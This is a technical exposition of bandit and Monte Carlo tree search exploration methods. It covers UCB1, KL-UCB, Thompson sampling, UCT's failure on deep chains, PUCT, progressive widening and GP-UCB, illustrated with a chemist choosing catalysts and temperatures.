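The KL-UCB proof needs an extra 3 ln ln t on the right-hand side, but the paper recommends leaving it out in practice. The regret of KL-UCB matches the Lai–Robbins limit when each reward is a success or a failure, and its guarantee holds for any rewards between 0 and 1.

Replacing d(p, q) with the simpler 2(p − q)² turns this condition into average + √(ln t / 2n), which is UCB1 with half the bonus. (*Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation* (2012) describes UCB as the version of KL-UCB for normally distributed rewards.) Garivier and Cappé show that a bonus of roughly this size lowers the guarantee from 8 ln n / Δ to ln n / 2Δ per option. For the catalysts, that reduces 56 ln n to 3.5 ln n. Most of the difference between UCB1 and the Lai–Robbins limit therefore comes from UCB1's very cautious δ. The more exact divergence accounts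 only for the reduction from 3.5 ln n to 2.8 ln n.

The divergence matters more when successes are rare. If the best option succeeds 10% of the time and another 5%, the halved bonus allows up to 200 ln n trials of the worse option, while KL-UCB allows only up to 60 ln n.

The three rules also differ on the decision after 20 trials:

| Rule | A | B | C | Next trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | 1.31 | 1.50 | 1.73 | C |
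| UCB with half the bonus | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.87 | B |
| KL-UCB | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.78 | B |

All three prefer B to A, although A has the higher average. Only UCB1 goes back to C, because its bonus is so large.

KL-UCB isn't always the best choice. When Garivier and Cappé tested rewards between 0 and 10 that varied much less than all-or-nothing rewards would, UCB-Tuned did far better than ordinary KL-UCB. UCB-Tuned is a variant by Auer and colleagues that estimates the variance of each option. Catalyst yields could well vary as little, since repeated runs of one reaction often give nearly the same result. But nobody had proved a regret bound for UCB-Tuned, and Garivier and Cappé found it risky.

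Garivier and Cappé could see the risk because they simulated each rule 50,000 times, and they found that 1,000 simulations or fewer were too few to measure it reliably. In most runs, regret is of the order of ln n. In a few, the best option has bad luck early on and the program neglects it for so long that regret is of the order of n. A chemist runs her experiment only once, so a low average regret doesn't protect her from a bad run.

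### Three other rules

The simplest alternative is ε-greedy, which picks an option at random with a small probability ε and otherwise uses the one with the best average. With ε = 0.1, its next trial after the first 20 would go to A 93% of the time and to B and C about 3% of the time each. A constant ε makes regret grow in proportion to the number of trials. Over 2,000 trials, the random picks alone add 47 to regret, slightly less than UCB1's estimated 57. Over 20,000 trials, they add 467, while UCB1's regret would be about 109.

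Auer and colleagues prove that regret becomes logarithmic if ε at trial n shrinks like cK/(d²n), where K is the number of options, c is a constant and d is no larger than the gap between the best two options. The designer has to know d, which is part of what the program is supposed to find out. The proof also requires c to be above 5, so with the three catalysts the program would choose at random for the first 375 trials.

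In Auer and colleagues' simulations, shrinking ε worked best on almost all of seven test problems when they tuned c for each one, but its results quickly got much worse when c was badly tuned. It also did worse when there were many poor options of differing quality, because its random picks don't favour the more promising ones. UCB-Tuned did about as well as the tuned version in most cases, without needing tuning. Designers still often use ε-greedy with neural networks, where exactly the same situation rarely recurs, so a program can't simply count its trials.

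Explore-then-commit tries every option m times, then always uses the one that did best. If its warm-up had ended after the 20 trials above, it would use A from then on. A well-chosen m can do better than UCB1. With success-or-failure trials and m = 40, the warm-up adds 28 to the regret, and the roughly 2% chance of settling on A adds about 9 over 2,000 trials. The total of 37 is well below UCB1's 57. But over 200,000 trials, the same m would give a regret of more than 900, because the chance of settling on the wrong catalyst doesn't shrink. The best m depends on the total number of trials and on the unknown gaps. Explore-then-commit makes sense when switching is expensive, as when a factory must be refitted for each catalyst. It also produces the cleanest data, since the number of warm-up trials doesn't depend on the results.

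Thompson sampling draws a random value from each option's posterior and picks the option with the highest draw. If each yield counts as that fraction of a success, the posteriors after the 20 trials are Beta(8.2, 5.8) for A, Beta(4, 4) for B and Beta(1, 3) for C. The program would pick A about 61% of the time, B 32% and C 6%. Thompson sampling's long-run guarantees are as good as those of KL-UCB in many standard problems. Han (2026), in *Thompson sampling*, notes that the version for normally distributed rewards reaches the Lai–Robbins limit, and says the method is popular because it works well in practice and is easy to adapt to more complex models.

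Thompson sampling is also convenient when results arrive late or in batches. If the chemist runs ten reactions at once, UCB1 gets no new results between choices, so without some adjustment it would use C for all ten. Thompson sampling would typically use A for six, B for three and C for one.

### When only the final recommendation counts

All these rules aim for low regret. Bubeck and colleagues proved that this goal conflicts with identifying the best option, a task called best-arm identification. With the three catalysts, for example, UCB1 has tried B about 1,780 times and A only 178 times after 2,000 success-or-failure trials, so the standard error of the difference between their averages is about 0.038. Splitting the trials evenly between A and B would reduce it to 0.020. A rule at the Lai–Robbins limit would try A only about 73 times, which would increase the standard error to 0.058.

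Best-arm identification has two standard forms. In the fixed-budget form, the chemist has a set number of trials and wants the smallest possible chance of naming the wrong catalyst. In the fixed-confidence form, she sets a limit on that chance in advance, at 5% for example, and wants to meet that limit in as few trials as possible. This form needs a rule for when to stop as well as one for what to try next. Track-and-Stop, a fixed-confidence method, uses the current averages to estimate how to divide trials among the catalysts so that the best one is identified soonest, and chooses each trial to move closer to that division.

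Upper confidence bounds can also be used to identify the best option. lil'UCB tries the option with the highest bound, but its bonus depends on how many times that option has been tried and the chosen confidence level, rather than on the total number of trials. It stops when one option's trials reach a set multiple of all the others' combined, and recommends that option.

### Can the program trust its own averages?

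The program uses earlier results to choose its trials, and this biases its final averages. Suppose A's true success rate is 0.6 and B's is 0.8. A greedy program tries each once, then gives a third trial to whichever did better, or to B if they tie. If B succeeds on its first trial, it gets the third trial and its expected average is 0.9. If both fail, B also gets the third trial, and its expected average is 0.4. If B fails and A succeeds, B's average stays at 0. Weighting these cases by their probabilities gives B an expected average of 0.752, which is below its true rate.

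Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that this happens generally. An option with a lucky start gets more trials, which bring its average back down, while one with an unlucky start gets fewer, so its average stays too low. Every option's average therefore tends to be too low if the program favours options that have done well, as UCB rules, greedy choice and Thompson sampling all do. In simulations of 8 to 40 trials, Nie and colleagues measured biases between −0.25 and −0.37 for rewards with a standard deviation of 1.

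*Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) shows that the program's reported result may well be too high. Nie and colleagues' theorem, which finds the average too low, applies when the option and the number of trials are both fixed in advance. Stopping when the results look good pushes the average up, and so does reporting whichever option won. If a program tested catalyst C until its first success and then stopped, on average it would report a success rate of 52% for a catalyst that works 30% of the time. With lil'UCB, the upward effects always outweigh the downward one, so the average of the option it recommends is too high.

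This matters when an agent writes up its own results as science. If it stops once it has a clear winner and compares the winner's average with those of the options it dropped, it will often exaggerate the difference. The simplest remedy is to retest the winner and its rivals in a fixed number of new trials, set beforehand, and report only those. Nie and colleagues tested a version of this in which the program takes two samples at every step, using one to choose and the other to estimate. The estimates were unbiased, but their mean squared error was slightly higher in the shorter simulations than without the split, because half the data went unused. Another of their methods, which corrects for the selection mathematically, removed at least 82% of the bias, but it requires the analyst to know the selection rule exactly and the program to add random noise to its choices.

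Over a long enough run, the bias matters less for some rules than for others. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) uses a condition called stability, from work by Lai and Wei in 1982. A rule is stable if, as the total number of trials grows, the number it gives each option can be predicted with a shrinking percentage error. Ordinary confidence intervals are then valid in the long run. *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (2025) cites proofs that UCB1 is stable under certain conditions.

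Thompson sampling is stable when one option is best, but Han proves that it isn't when two or more options tie for best. The share of trials it gives each of two equally good catalysts stays random however many trials it runs, so the usual confidence intervals are wrong, and Han derives corrected ones. Experimenters often suspect that two treatments are equally good, which gives them a reason to prefer UCB1. These results don't help much in an experiment with only 20 trials.

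### What the guarantees assume

Auer and colleagues' proof for UCB1 assumes stationary rewards, meaning that each option's true average stays the same. It allows dependence between the results of different options, and some dependence between successive results of one option. But a catalyst that wears out isn't stationary. Suppose B's true average drops from 0.8 to 0.5 after 2,000 trials. B's 1,780 old results would keep its observed average high, and it would take another 3,560 trials of B to bring that average down to A's 0.6. A program can reduce this problem by discarding old results, but it then has less data. In *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues make no statistical assumptions about rewards, but their guarantees are weaker, and regret can grow like √n instead of ln n.

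UCB1 also assumes that rewards are bounded and that the designer knows the range. If rewards run from 0 to 10, she has to divide them by 10 or make the bonus ten times as large. Rewards between 0 and 1 can still be badly scaled. If all the yields fall between 0.70 and 0.75, the bonus is far larger than the differences between them, and UCB1 will spread its trials almost evenly for a long time. If a result can occasionally be enormous, such as the speed-up from a change to a computer program, there may be no sensible upper limit.

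Finally, the designer has to list the options beforehand. UCB1 starts by trying each one, so with 50 catalysts and 20 trials it would run out of trials before comparing any bounds. It also treats the options as unrelated, so a good result with one ligand doesn't change its estimate for a nearly identical one. If the best catalyst isn't on the list, UCB1 will find the best one listed. Its regret is measured against that one, and its bounds won't show that a better one exists.

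## How does UCT extend the rule to sequences of choices, and when does it fail?

UCB1 handles one choice at a time. A synthesis with six steps and ten options at each step has a million possible sequences, and a program that treated each sequence as an arm would have to try them all before comparing their bounds. But each first step is shared by 100,000 sequences, so a trial of one of them is evidence about the rest.

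Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses this overlap. It grows a tree of possible action sequences by running trials, usually in a simulator, and keeps an average result for every node, so sequences with the same beginning share their data. Coulom's *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* combined tree search with averages over random trial runs. In *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006) applied UCB1 at every node and called the result UCT, for "UCB applied to trees".

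### Four trials on a small tree

Suppose the chemist has a simulator of a two-step synthesis. The program first chooses solvent X or Y, then a low or high temperature. The yield with X is 0.5 at the low temperature and 0.6 at the high one, while the yields with Y are 0.2 and 0.9. The same choices always give the same yield, but the program isn't given the yields in advance.

Each trial has four phases:

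- In *selection*, the program starts at the top of the tree (the root) and follows the UCB rule down until it reaches a node with an untried action.
- In *expansion*, it tries one such action and adds a node for it.
- In *simulation*, it completes the sequence with random choices and gets a reward.
- In *backpropagation*, it adds one visit and the reward to the record of every node on the path.

The first four trials might go like this:

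| Trial | Choices | Yield | X: visits, average | Y: visits, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X (new), then high at random | 0.6 | 1, 0.60 | none |
| 2 | Y (new), then low at random | 0.2 | 1, 0.60 | 1, 0.20 |
| 3 | X, then low (new) | 0.5 | 2, 0.55 | 1, 0.20 |
| 4 | Y, then high (new) | 0.9 | 2, 0.55 | 2, 0.55 |

At a node with N visits, UCT picks the action with the highest value of

average so far + √(2 ln N / n),

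where n is the number of times it has picked that action at that node. Before trial 3, the root has had two visits, and the bounds are 1.78 for X and 1.38 for Y. Before trial 4, they are 1.60 for X and 1.68 for Y, so the program goes back to Y although its only result was poor. When time runs out, it recommends the first action with the highest average. (Kocsis and Szepesvári write the bonus as 2C√(ln N / n), which equals UCB1's when C = 1/√2. If every one of D steps can earn a reward of up to 1, they multiply it by D.)

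A program that always chose at random would rate X and Y equally, at 0.55 each, however many trials it ran. In Kocsis and Szepesvári's tests on artificial games, this kind of search kept choosing wrong moves at a significant rate. UCT does better because, after choosing Y, it increasingly chooses the high temperature.

### Why the averages drift

That shift also makes UCT hard to analyse. Y's average rises from 0.2 after one visit to 0.55 after two and about 0.83 after 100 because the program picks the high temperature more often, even though the simulator hasn't changed. UCB1's guarantee requires each option's true average to stay the same, and in a tree this holds only for the last choice before the reward. Further up, each node's results depend on choices below it that keep changing.

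Kocsis and Szepesvári's analysis allows for this drift as long as each action's expected average settles down and large deviations from it are about as rare as Hoeffding's inequality would make them. The expected number of times UCT picks an action whose value is Δ below the best is then at most

64C² ln N / Δ² + 2N₀ + π²/3,

where N₀ is the number of visits after which the bonus is always at least twice the remaining drift. The argument then works up the tree. The conditions hold at the bottom, and if they hold at one level, the behaviour of UCB1 there is supposed to make them hold at the level above.

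From this, Kocsis and Szepesvári conclude that UCT converges. In a problem with a fixed number of steps, the error in the root's expected average after n trials is on the order of (ln n)/n, and the probability of recommending the wrong first action goes to zero as n grows. But the result doesn't limit how large N₀ can be.

### A chain that hides its best reward

Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, constructed a problem in which convergence takes absurdly long. At each step, the program either stops or continues. For a chain of depth 4, the rewards are:

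| Times it continues | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 |

The best plan is to continue every time, but at each step before the last, it looks as if stopping earlier would have been better. If UCT tries stopping first at every new node, it finds the reward of 1 on trial 36. In those 36 trials, it stops immediately 26 times, continues at least once in 10, at least twice in 4, and at least three times in 2.

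Even then, UCT would recommend stopping. The 10 trials that continued average 0.45, compared with 0.75 for stopping, and the program has to find the reward of 1 many more times before continuing has the higher average.

At depths of 3, 4 and 5, the first success comes on trials 12, 36 and 150. Full trees with two actions at every node have only 8, 16 and 32 endpoints at those depths, so checking every endpoint would take fewer trials in all three cases.

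The delay grows so fast because each step multiplies the difficulty of the one before it. Let D be the depth, m₀ the number of trials so far, and m₁ the number in which the program continued at the first step. Until it finds the reward of 1, the average for continuing is at least 1/D below the reward for stopping, so UCT continues only if the bonus makes up the difference. This requires

√(2 ln m₀ / m₁) ≥ 1/D, or m₀ ≥ e^(m₁/2D²).

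The same inequality connects m₁ to m₂, the number of trials that continued at least twice, and so on down the chain. Once these numbers are large enough, each step back towards the root applies another exponential.

Coquelin and Munos's proof starts this calculation at the bottom of the chain, where the node has had only two visits. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) points out that this is an oversight, because when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the factors of D² cancel the growth if the numbers start that small. Orseau and Munos repair the proof by noting that stopping always has the higher average, so UCT picks it at least as often as continuing. The number of visits therefore at least doubles with each step up from the bottom, and once it is large enough, the exponential growth outweighs the factors of D².

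For a chain of depth 16, the repaired formula gives at least e³², or about 80 trillion, trials before the first success. A full tree of that depth has 65,536 endpoints. At depth 20, the formula stacks four exponentials. The first gives e⁴⁰, and the second is already e to the power of about 300 trillion. (The paper's own worked examples are larger than its formulas give.)

Coquelin and Munos call UCT too optimistic, meaning that it explores too little. UCB1 avoids this problem because an option's bound is rarely below its true value. On a deep chain, UCT's bound for continuing falls below the true value of 1 because the average includes so many trials that stopped too early. Coquelin and Munos prove that a much larger bonus for nodes near the root prevents this. But even if one branch contained only rewards of 0 and the other only rewards of 1, this version would try both about equally often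 for a time that grows exponentially with depth.

### A gap in the proof, and a larger bonus

The chain shows that UCT can be slow, but it doesn't contradict Kocsis and Szepesvári's claim that UCT eventually converges. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, object to the proof of that claim. To get from one level of the tree to the next, the proof needs the probability of a large deviation in a node's average to fall exponentially. The fuller version of the proof uses a lemma to show this, but the lemma requires a form of independence that the rewards in the tree don't have.

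A better lemma may not exist. Shah and colleagues cite work by Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári showing that even in an ordinary bandit problem, the chance of very high regret under UCB falls only as a power of the deviation. Garivier and Cappé saw the same thing in simulations, where a few runs neglected the best option for a very long time. In a tree, each such run would become the data for the node above.

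Shah and colleagues therefore replace the logarithm with a power. Apart from constants, their bonus is

N^(1/4) / √n.

For an action tried 100 times at a node with 10,000 visits, this bonus is 1.0, compared with 0.43 for UCB1's. If the node reaches a million visits and the action still has only 100 tries, the bonus is 3.2, compared with 0.53, so the search returns to neglected actions much sooner.

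With this bonus, they prove that after n trials the expected estimate of the root's value is within

γ^H · ε₀ + O(n^(−1/2))

of the true value. H is the depth of the search, ε₀ is the largest error in the program's guesses about the value of the states where the search stops, and γ is a number below 1 by which the program discounts rewards for each step it has to wait. Looking further ahead reduces the first term, and running more trials reduces the second. Auger, Couëtoux and Teytaud (2013), in *Continuous Upper Confidence Trees with Polynomial Exploration*, had already published a proof of convergence for a search with a polynomial bonus.

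This doesn't solve the problem of the chain. N^(1/4)/√n is the same as √(√N / n), which Coquelin and Munos had also tried. Orseau and Munos prove that with this bonus the first success takes at least

2^(2^⌊D − 2 − 4 log₂ D⌋)

trials, where the half-brackets mean rounding down. At depth 32, this is 2¹⁰²⁴, while a full tree has 2³², or about 4 billion, endpoints. The two results are compatible because the O(n^(−1/2)) term hides a constant that depends on the tree. The error does eventually shrink like 1/√n, but on a deep chain that may start to matter only after more trials than any computer could run.

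Shah and colleagues' guarantee also requires that an action taken in a given state always lead to the same next state. A real reaction might produce the intended compound 80% of the time and a by-product otherwise. Cömer, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions*, extend the result to random outcomes with fixed probabilities. At each level, they first use Hoeffding's inequality to show that each outcome occurs about as often as its probability implies, so an action's average behaves almost as well as the averages of the states it leads to. They then apply Shah and colleagues' result to the choice between actions. In a test on FrozenLake, a small grid world with slippery moves, the regret of the best action in a state next to the goal became smaller and less variable as the number of simulations grew.

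To set the constants in the bonus so that the guarantee applies, a designer needs an estimate of the gap between the best and second-best actions, which she usually doesn't have. Cömer and colleagues also note that the probabilities must stay fixed over time, so the guarantee doesn't cover a catalyst that wears out between trials. Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*, prove a similar result for a planner that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, though their bound on the error grows exponentially with the planner's risk aversion.

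### Why UCT often works anyway

Coquelin and Munos designed the chain so that every early result favors the wrong choice. But in many real problems, a good first step improves most of the sequences that follow it, so even an average over poor continuations is useful. Researchers believe that UCT adapts to such problems automatically. For example, if all the endpoints below each node at depth d have the same value, its regret should be that of a tree of depth d, however deep the full tree. The safer version with the larger bonus loses this advantage.

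Kocsis and Szepesvári tested UCT on artificial games in which each move had a hidden value and the sum of the values decided the winner, so a strong move helped in every continuation. With B moves per position and D moves per game, the number of trials UCT needed to find the right move grew roughly like B^(D/2), the square root of the number of possible games. This is about the same growth rate as that of alpha-beta search, a standard exact method for games. With two moves per position and a depth of 20, B^(D/2) is about a thousand, while the number of possible games is about a million. The version they tested used a smaller bonus deeper in the tree, so these results aren't a test of the exact rule in their theorem.

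Progress in computer Go is further evidence. Huang and Müller, in *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go*, credit tree search with huge improvements but also describe the programs' typical weaknesses. Many played badly when there were several fights on the board at once, or in a *seki*, a standoff that neither player can safely break.

A designer can also avoid some bad cases by using what she knows about the simulator. On the chain, if she knew the rewards never varied, she could have the program mark each stopping point as finished after one visit, and it would need only five trials at depth 4. Orseau and Munos say their lower bounds don't apply to a search that does this.

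Another remedy is to design the search to minimise simple regret, which is often a better measure for trials in a simulator than the cumulative regret that UCB keeps low. Painter, Baioumy and colleagues (2024), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration*, ran UCT on a chain of depth 10, where it kept recommending the immediate reward of 0.9. Their method, Boltzmann Tree Search, picks actions at random with probabilities that increase with their estimated values. It also gives each node the value of its best action instead of the average of its results. Once the search had found the reward of 1 at the end of the chain, that value would pass straight up to the root.

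Painter and colleagues prove that the expected simple regret of their method falls exponentially with the number of trials, at a rate that depends on the problem. In *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, Domshlak and Feldman argue that UCT is unlikely to be the best choice for planning the next action, even though most of the success stories at the time used it.

Using the best value instead of the average can mislead when results are noisy, because the highest result may just have been lucky. Coulom's method starts with a value close to the average and moves towards the best value as visits accumulate. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) uses a power mean, which falls between the average and the best value because it gives high results more weight. The paper proves convergence for continuous actions and random outcomes.

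### What a learned prior adds

UCT tries every action at a node once before it repeats any. In Go, with hundreds of legal moves in many positions, this uses up most of the search on moves that a good player would never consider. AlphaGo and its successors, including AlphaZero, use a variant called PUCT, which picks the action with the highest value of

average so far + c · P · √N / (1 + n).

P is the prior, a guess, made before the search, about how promising the action is. A neural network calculates the priors from the current position, and they add up to 1. The constant c is typically a small number such as 2 or 4.

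Suppose a node has had 100 visits, c is 2, and untried actions start with an average of 0. An action with a prior of 0.3, an average of 0.5 and 20 tries scores 0.79. An untried action with a prior of 0.1 scores 2, so the search would choose it over the first. But an untried action with a prior of 0.01 scores only 0.2. If the first action's score stayed at 0.79, the search wouldn't try the unlikely one until the node reached about 1,500 visits.

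The prior therefore lets the search concentrate its trials on a few plausible actions and look further ahead. The prior matters most at nodes with few visits, because an action's bonus shrinks roughly like 1/n after n trials, and the choice then depends mostly on the action's average result. AlphaZero also replaces the random moves that complete each trial with a neural network's estimate of the position's value, so even a first visit can be informative.

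A bad prior can keep the search from finding the best action. With a prior of 0.0001 and c = 2, the search must visit the node 6.25 million times before an untried action's bonus reaches 0.5. With a prior of 0, the bonus is always 0. AlphaZero learned its priors by playing against itself, though its designers supplied the rules.

Orseau and Munos also extended their lower bound to this kind of search. On the chain, they gave stopping and continuing equal priors and used the average of actual rewards in place of a network's estimates. The search then needs at least

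2^(2^⌊D − 1 − 2 log₂(kD)⌋)

trials to find the reward of 1, where k is c times the prior, or c/2. For c = 4 and a depth of 20, this is 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, while a full tree has about a million endpoints. The result shows that PUCT's formula doesn't protect it from the chain. It doesn't show that AlphaZero would fail with trained networks, because a prior that strongly favoured continuing would lead it to the end quickly. A prior that favoured stopping would make the delay even longer.

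### When there are too many actions to list

*A0C* (2018) points out that PUCT still has to calculate a score for every action. If the chemist can set the temperature to any value between 20 and 100 degrees, there are infinitely many actions. UCT would never try the same temperature twice, because it always chooses an untried action first. After 100 visits it would have one result for each of 100 temperatures, and it would have learned almost nothing about the later steps, because every trial would have started a new branch.

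Progressive widening limits how many actions a node can have. The search adds a new one only if

number of children < kN^α,

where N is the node's number of visits and the designer chooses k > 0 and α between 0 and 1. Otherwise it picks among the existing children with its usual rule. With k = 1 and α = ½, the limit is √N. Counting the current visit in N, the search adds a second temperature on visit 2, a third on visit 5 and a fourth on visit 10. The numbers then grow like this:

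| Visits to the node | Temperatures | Average visits per temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 |

Over time, the search tries more temperatures and collects more results for each one. A larger α spreads the visits over more temperatures. With α = ¾, 10,000 visits would give 1,000 temperatures with 10 visits each, while α = ¼ would give only 10 temperatures with 1,000 visits each.

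The idea was first applied to long but finite lists of moves. In *Progressive Strategies for Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Chaslot, Winands and colleagues first cut the number of moves under consideration and then gradually increased it again, using knowledge of the game to guide the search. This works best if the good moves come first. With continuous actions, the search can draw each new one at random or from a learned policy. *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (2026) uses a learned policy to plan how a robot should move several objects. AutoDiscovery applies progressive widening to hypotheses, which also can't be listed in full.

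Because the limit depends on visits, the search adds most new actions in parts of the tree that already look promising. This usually saves time, but on a problem like the chain, the search would add still more actions around the early rewards and few near the end.

Limiting the actions isn't enough if their outcomes are also continuous and random. If the same temperature setting gives a slightly different concentration in every trial, each trial leads to a new state, and the program can't build up averages for what to do next. *Continuous Upper Confidence Trees* describes a problem of this kind on which UCT fails even with progressive widening and unlimited computing time. The paper's remedy, double progressive widening, also limits the number of outcomes. When an action has reached its limit, the program reuses an earlier outcome instead of generating a new one. *Online algorithms for POMDPs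 with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* (2017) uses a version in which the chance of reusing an outcome is proportional to how often the simulator has produced it.

Widening lets a program try temperatures that nobody listed, such as 63.7 degrees, but only within the range the chemist gave it. If the reaction needs a solvent that isn't among the program's actions, widening can't add it.

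## How can an agent explore when it cannot try everything?

UCB1 has to try every option once before it can choose among them, so it can't help a chemist who has 5,000 candidate ligands and material for 100 trials. With progressive widening, her program could start with a few ligands, but it would still treat them as unrelated. To do better, the program has to assume that similar ligands give similar yields.

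### Learning about one option from another

The simplest such assumption is that the yield is a weighted sum of a few features, such as a ligand's size and how strongly it donates electrons. The program then has to estimate one weight per feature instead of one average per ligand. LinUCB, which Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) introduced in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, works this way. It picks the option with the highest value of

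xᵀθ + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x),

where x is the option's list of features and θ holds the estimated weights. A is the identity matrix plus xxᵀ for every past trial, and α sets the size of the bonus.

The square root is large when x has little in common with the options tried so far. Suppose there are two features, and the program has tried the ligand (1, 0) three times. The square root is now 0.5 for that ligand and still 1 for (0, 1), as it was before any trials. For (0.8, 0.6) it has fallen from 1 to 0.72, so the program has learned something about this ligand without trying it.

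Li and colleagues designed LinUCB to choose news stories for Yahoo's front page. On a log of 33 million events, it got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored features, and its advantage grew when data were scarcer. In the simplest version, each story has its own weights, so the program learns from a click how similar readers may respond to that story, but learns nothing about other stories. A hybrid version adds weights that all the stories share.

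### Three measured temperatures

A weighted sum is too simple for a yield that rises with temperature, peaks and then falls. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, use a Gaussian process instead. This is a probability distribution over whole functions, in which the values at any set of points are jointly normal. The designer chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the values at x and x′. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

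k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2l²),

where l is the distance over which values stay similar. With l = 10 degrees, the correlation between yields is 0.61 at 10 degrees apart and 0.01 at 30. This kernel also assumes a very smooth function, which is false if the catalyst breaks down abruptly at some temperature. Matérn kernels, another family, allow rougher functions.

After some trials with results y, the program's estimate μ(x) and its uncertainty σ(x) are

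μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y,
σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k(x),

where K holds the covariances between the measured points, k(x) those between x and the measured points, and s² is the noise variance. GP-UCB then tries the point with the highest value of

μ(x) + √β · σ(x).

Suppose the chemist can set any whole number of degrees from 20 to 100. Before any trials, she expects a yield of about 50% at every temperature, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Her measurements have a standard deviation of 2 points. She gets 40% at 30 degrees, 70% at 50 and 60% at 80. With √β = 2, the program calculates:

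| Temperature | Estimated yield | Standard deviation | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 55.2 | 12.0 | 79.2 |
| 50 | 69.8 | 2.0 | 73.8 |
| 63 | 61.4 | 17.5 | 96.3 |
| 100 | 51.3 | 19.8 | 90.9 |

The highest bound is at 63 degrees, in the gap between two good results. A greedy program would try about 51 degrees and learn very little, while one designed only to reduce uncertainty would try 100. If the trial at 63 gives about the expected 61%, the highest bound moves to about 97 degrees.

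GP-UCB's guarantee requires β = 2 ln(Mt²π²/6δ), where M is the number of options, t is the trial number and δ is the allowed probability of error. For the fourth trial and δ = 10%, √β is 4.5. But Srinivas and colleagues found that dividing β by 5 worked better in their simulations, which reduces √β to the value of 2 used above.

### Why learning limits regret

If the unknown function really is a draw from the assumed Gaussian process, then with probability at least 1 − δ the regret after T trials satisfies

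R(T) ≤ √(C · T · β · γ(T)), with C = 8 / ln(1 + 1/s²).

Here s² is measured relative to a prior variance of 1, and β takes its value at trial T. γ(T) is the maximum information gain, the most that any T trials could reduce the entropy of the program's beliefs about the function. It equals the largest value of ½ ln det(I + K/s²) over all choices of T points to measure.

The proof relates the regret of a trial to the information it provides. As long as the true function stays within its bounds, a trial at x has a regret of at most 2√β · σ(x) and provides ½ ln(1 + σ²(x)/s²) of information. A trial can therefore have a large regret only where the uncertainty σ(x) is high, and a trial there also provides a lot of information. Since T trials can provide at most γ(T) of information in total, the program can't make many trials with a large regret.

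If the options are unrelated and there are at least T of them, γ(T) is (T/2) ln(1 + 1/s²). The bound is then 2T√β, which does not rule out a loss on every trial. With the squared exponential kernel in d dimensions, γ(T) grows only like (ln T)^(d+1), so the average regret per trial goes to zero even when there are infinitely many options, though β must then be larger. For a linear function of d features, γ(T) grows even more slowly, like d ln T.

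The guarantee is weaker for a fixed function that is smooth in the kernel's sense than for a random draw. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020) gives bounds of √(γ(T)·T) for a random draw and γ(T)·√T for a fixed function, ignoring logarithmic factors.

GP-UCB is a form of Bayesian optimisation, which uses a probabilistic model to choose trials of a function that takes a lot of time or money to measure. Safe variants also avoid settings that might be dangerous. An older rule picks the point with the highest expected improvement, the average amount by which its result would beat the best so far. On temperature readings from 46 sensors in an Intel laboratory, Srinivas and colleagues found no significant difference between GP-UCB and expected improvement.

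### When only the record counts

A chemist looking for a new material may not care about her total yield. If one compound in 1,000 trials is exceptional, the 999 failures hardly matter. Regret includes those failures, so a rule that keeps regret low tends to avoid families of compounds that usually fail but occasionally produce something remarkable.

In the max K-armed bandit problem, the goal is to get the highest single reward. Kikkawa and Ohno (2024), in *Materials Discovery using Max K-Armed Bandit*, test their algorithm on three arms whose rewards are normally distributed, with averages of 1, 0 and −1 and standard deviations of 1, 2 and 3. UCB1 would settle on the first arm, which has the highest average. But the best of 10,000 rewards would be about 4.9 from the first arm and 10.6 from the third. With three trials or fewer, the first arm is still the better choice, so the best arm depends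 on the number of trials.

Their algorithm, MaxSearch, rates each arm by an upper confidence bound on its expected improvement,

EI = ∫ P(reward > u) du, from u = r to ∞,

where r is the best reward so far. If r is 4 and the program knows the distributions, another trial raises the record by an average of 0.0004 with the first arm, 0.017 with the second and 0.06 with the third. Since it doesn't know them, one version of MaxSearch calculates the improvement from upper bounds on each arm's mean and variance.

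MaxSearch found the best arm sooner than the other algorithms in this test, while ordinary UCB mostly chose the wrong one. When all three arms had the same variance, ordinary UCB did best, because the arm with the highest average was also the most likely to produce the record.

Kikkawa and Ohno then used tree search to build molecules piece by piece from more than 60 trillion possibilities, with 10,000 trials per run. MaxSearch did better than ordinary UCB on critical pressure, viscosity and polar surface area, especially late in the search, but ordinary UCB found the highest boiling points. They attribute this exception to their boiling point formula, which adds up a contribution from each fragment, so fragments that raise the average also lead to the highest boiling points.

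All four properties came from formulas rather than laboratory measurements, and the search didn't consider whether anyone could make the molecules. The formulas also gave each molecule the same value every time, whereas a record in a laboratory might just be a lucky measurement. One version of MaxSearch can also fail when rewards fall into separate groups. For example, an arm whose rewards are always 0 or 1 can't beat a record of 1, but that version may keep choosing it.

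### A corridor that defeats random action

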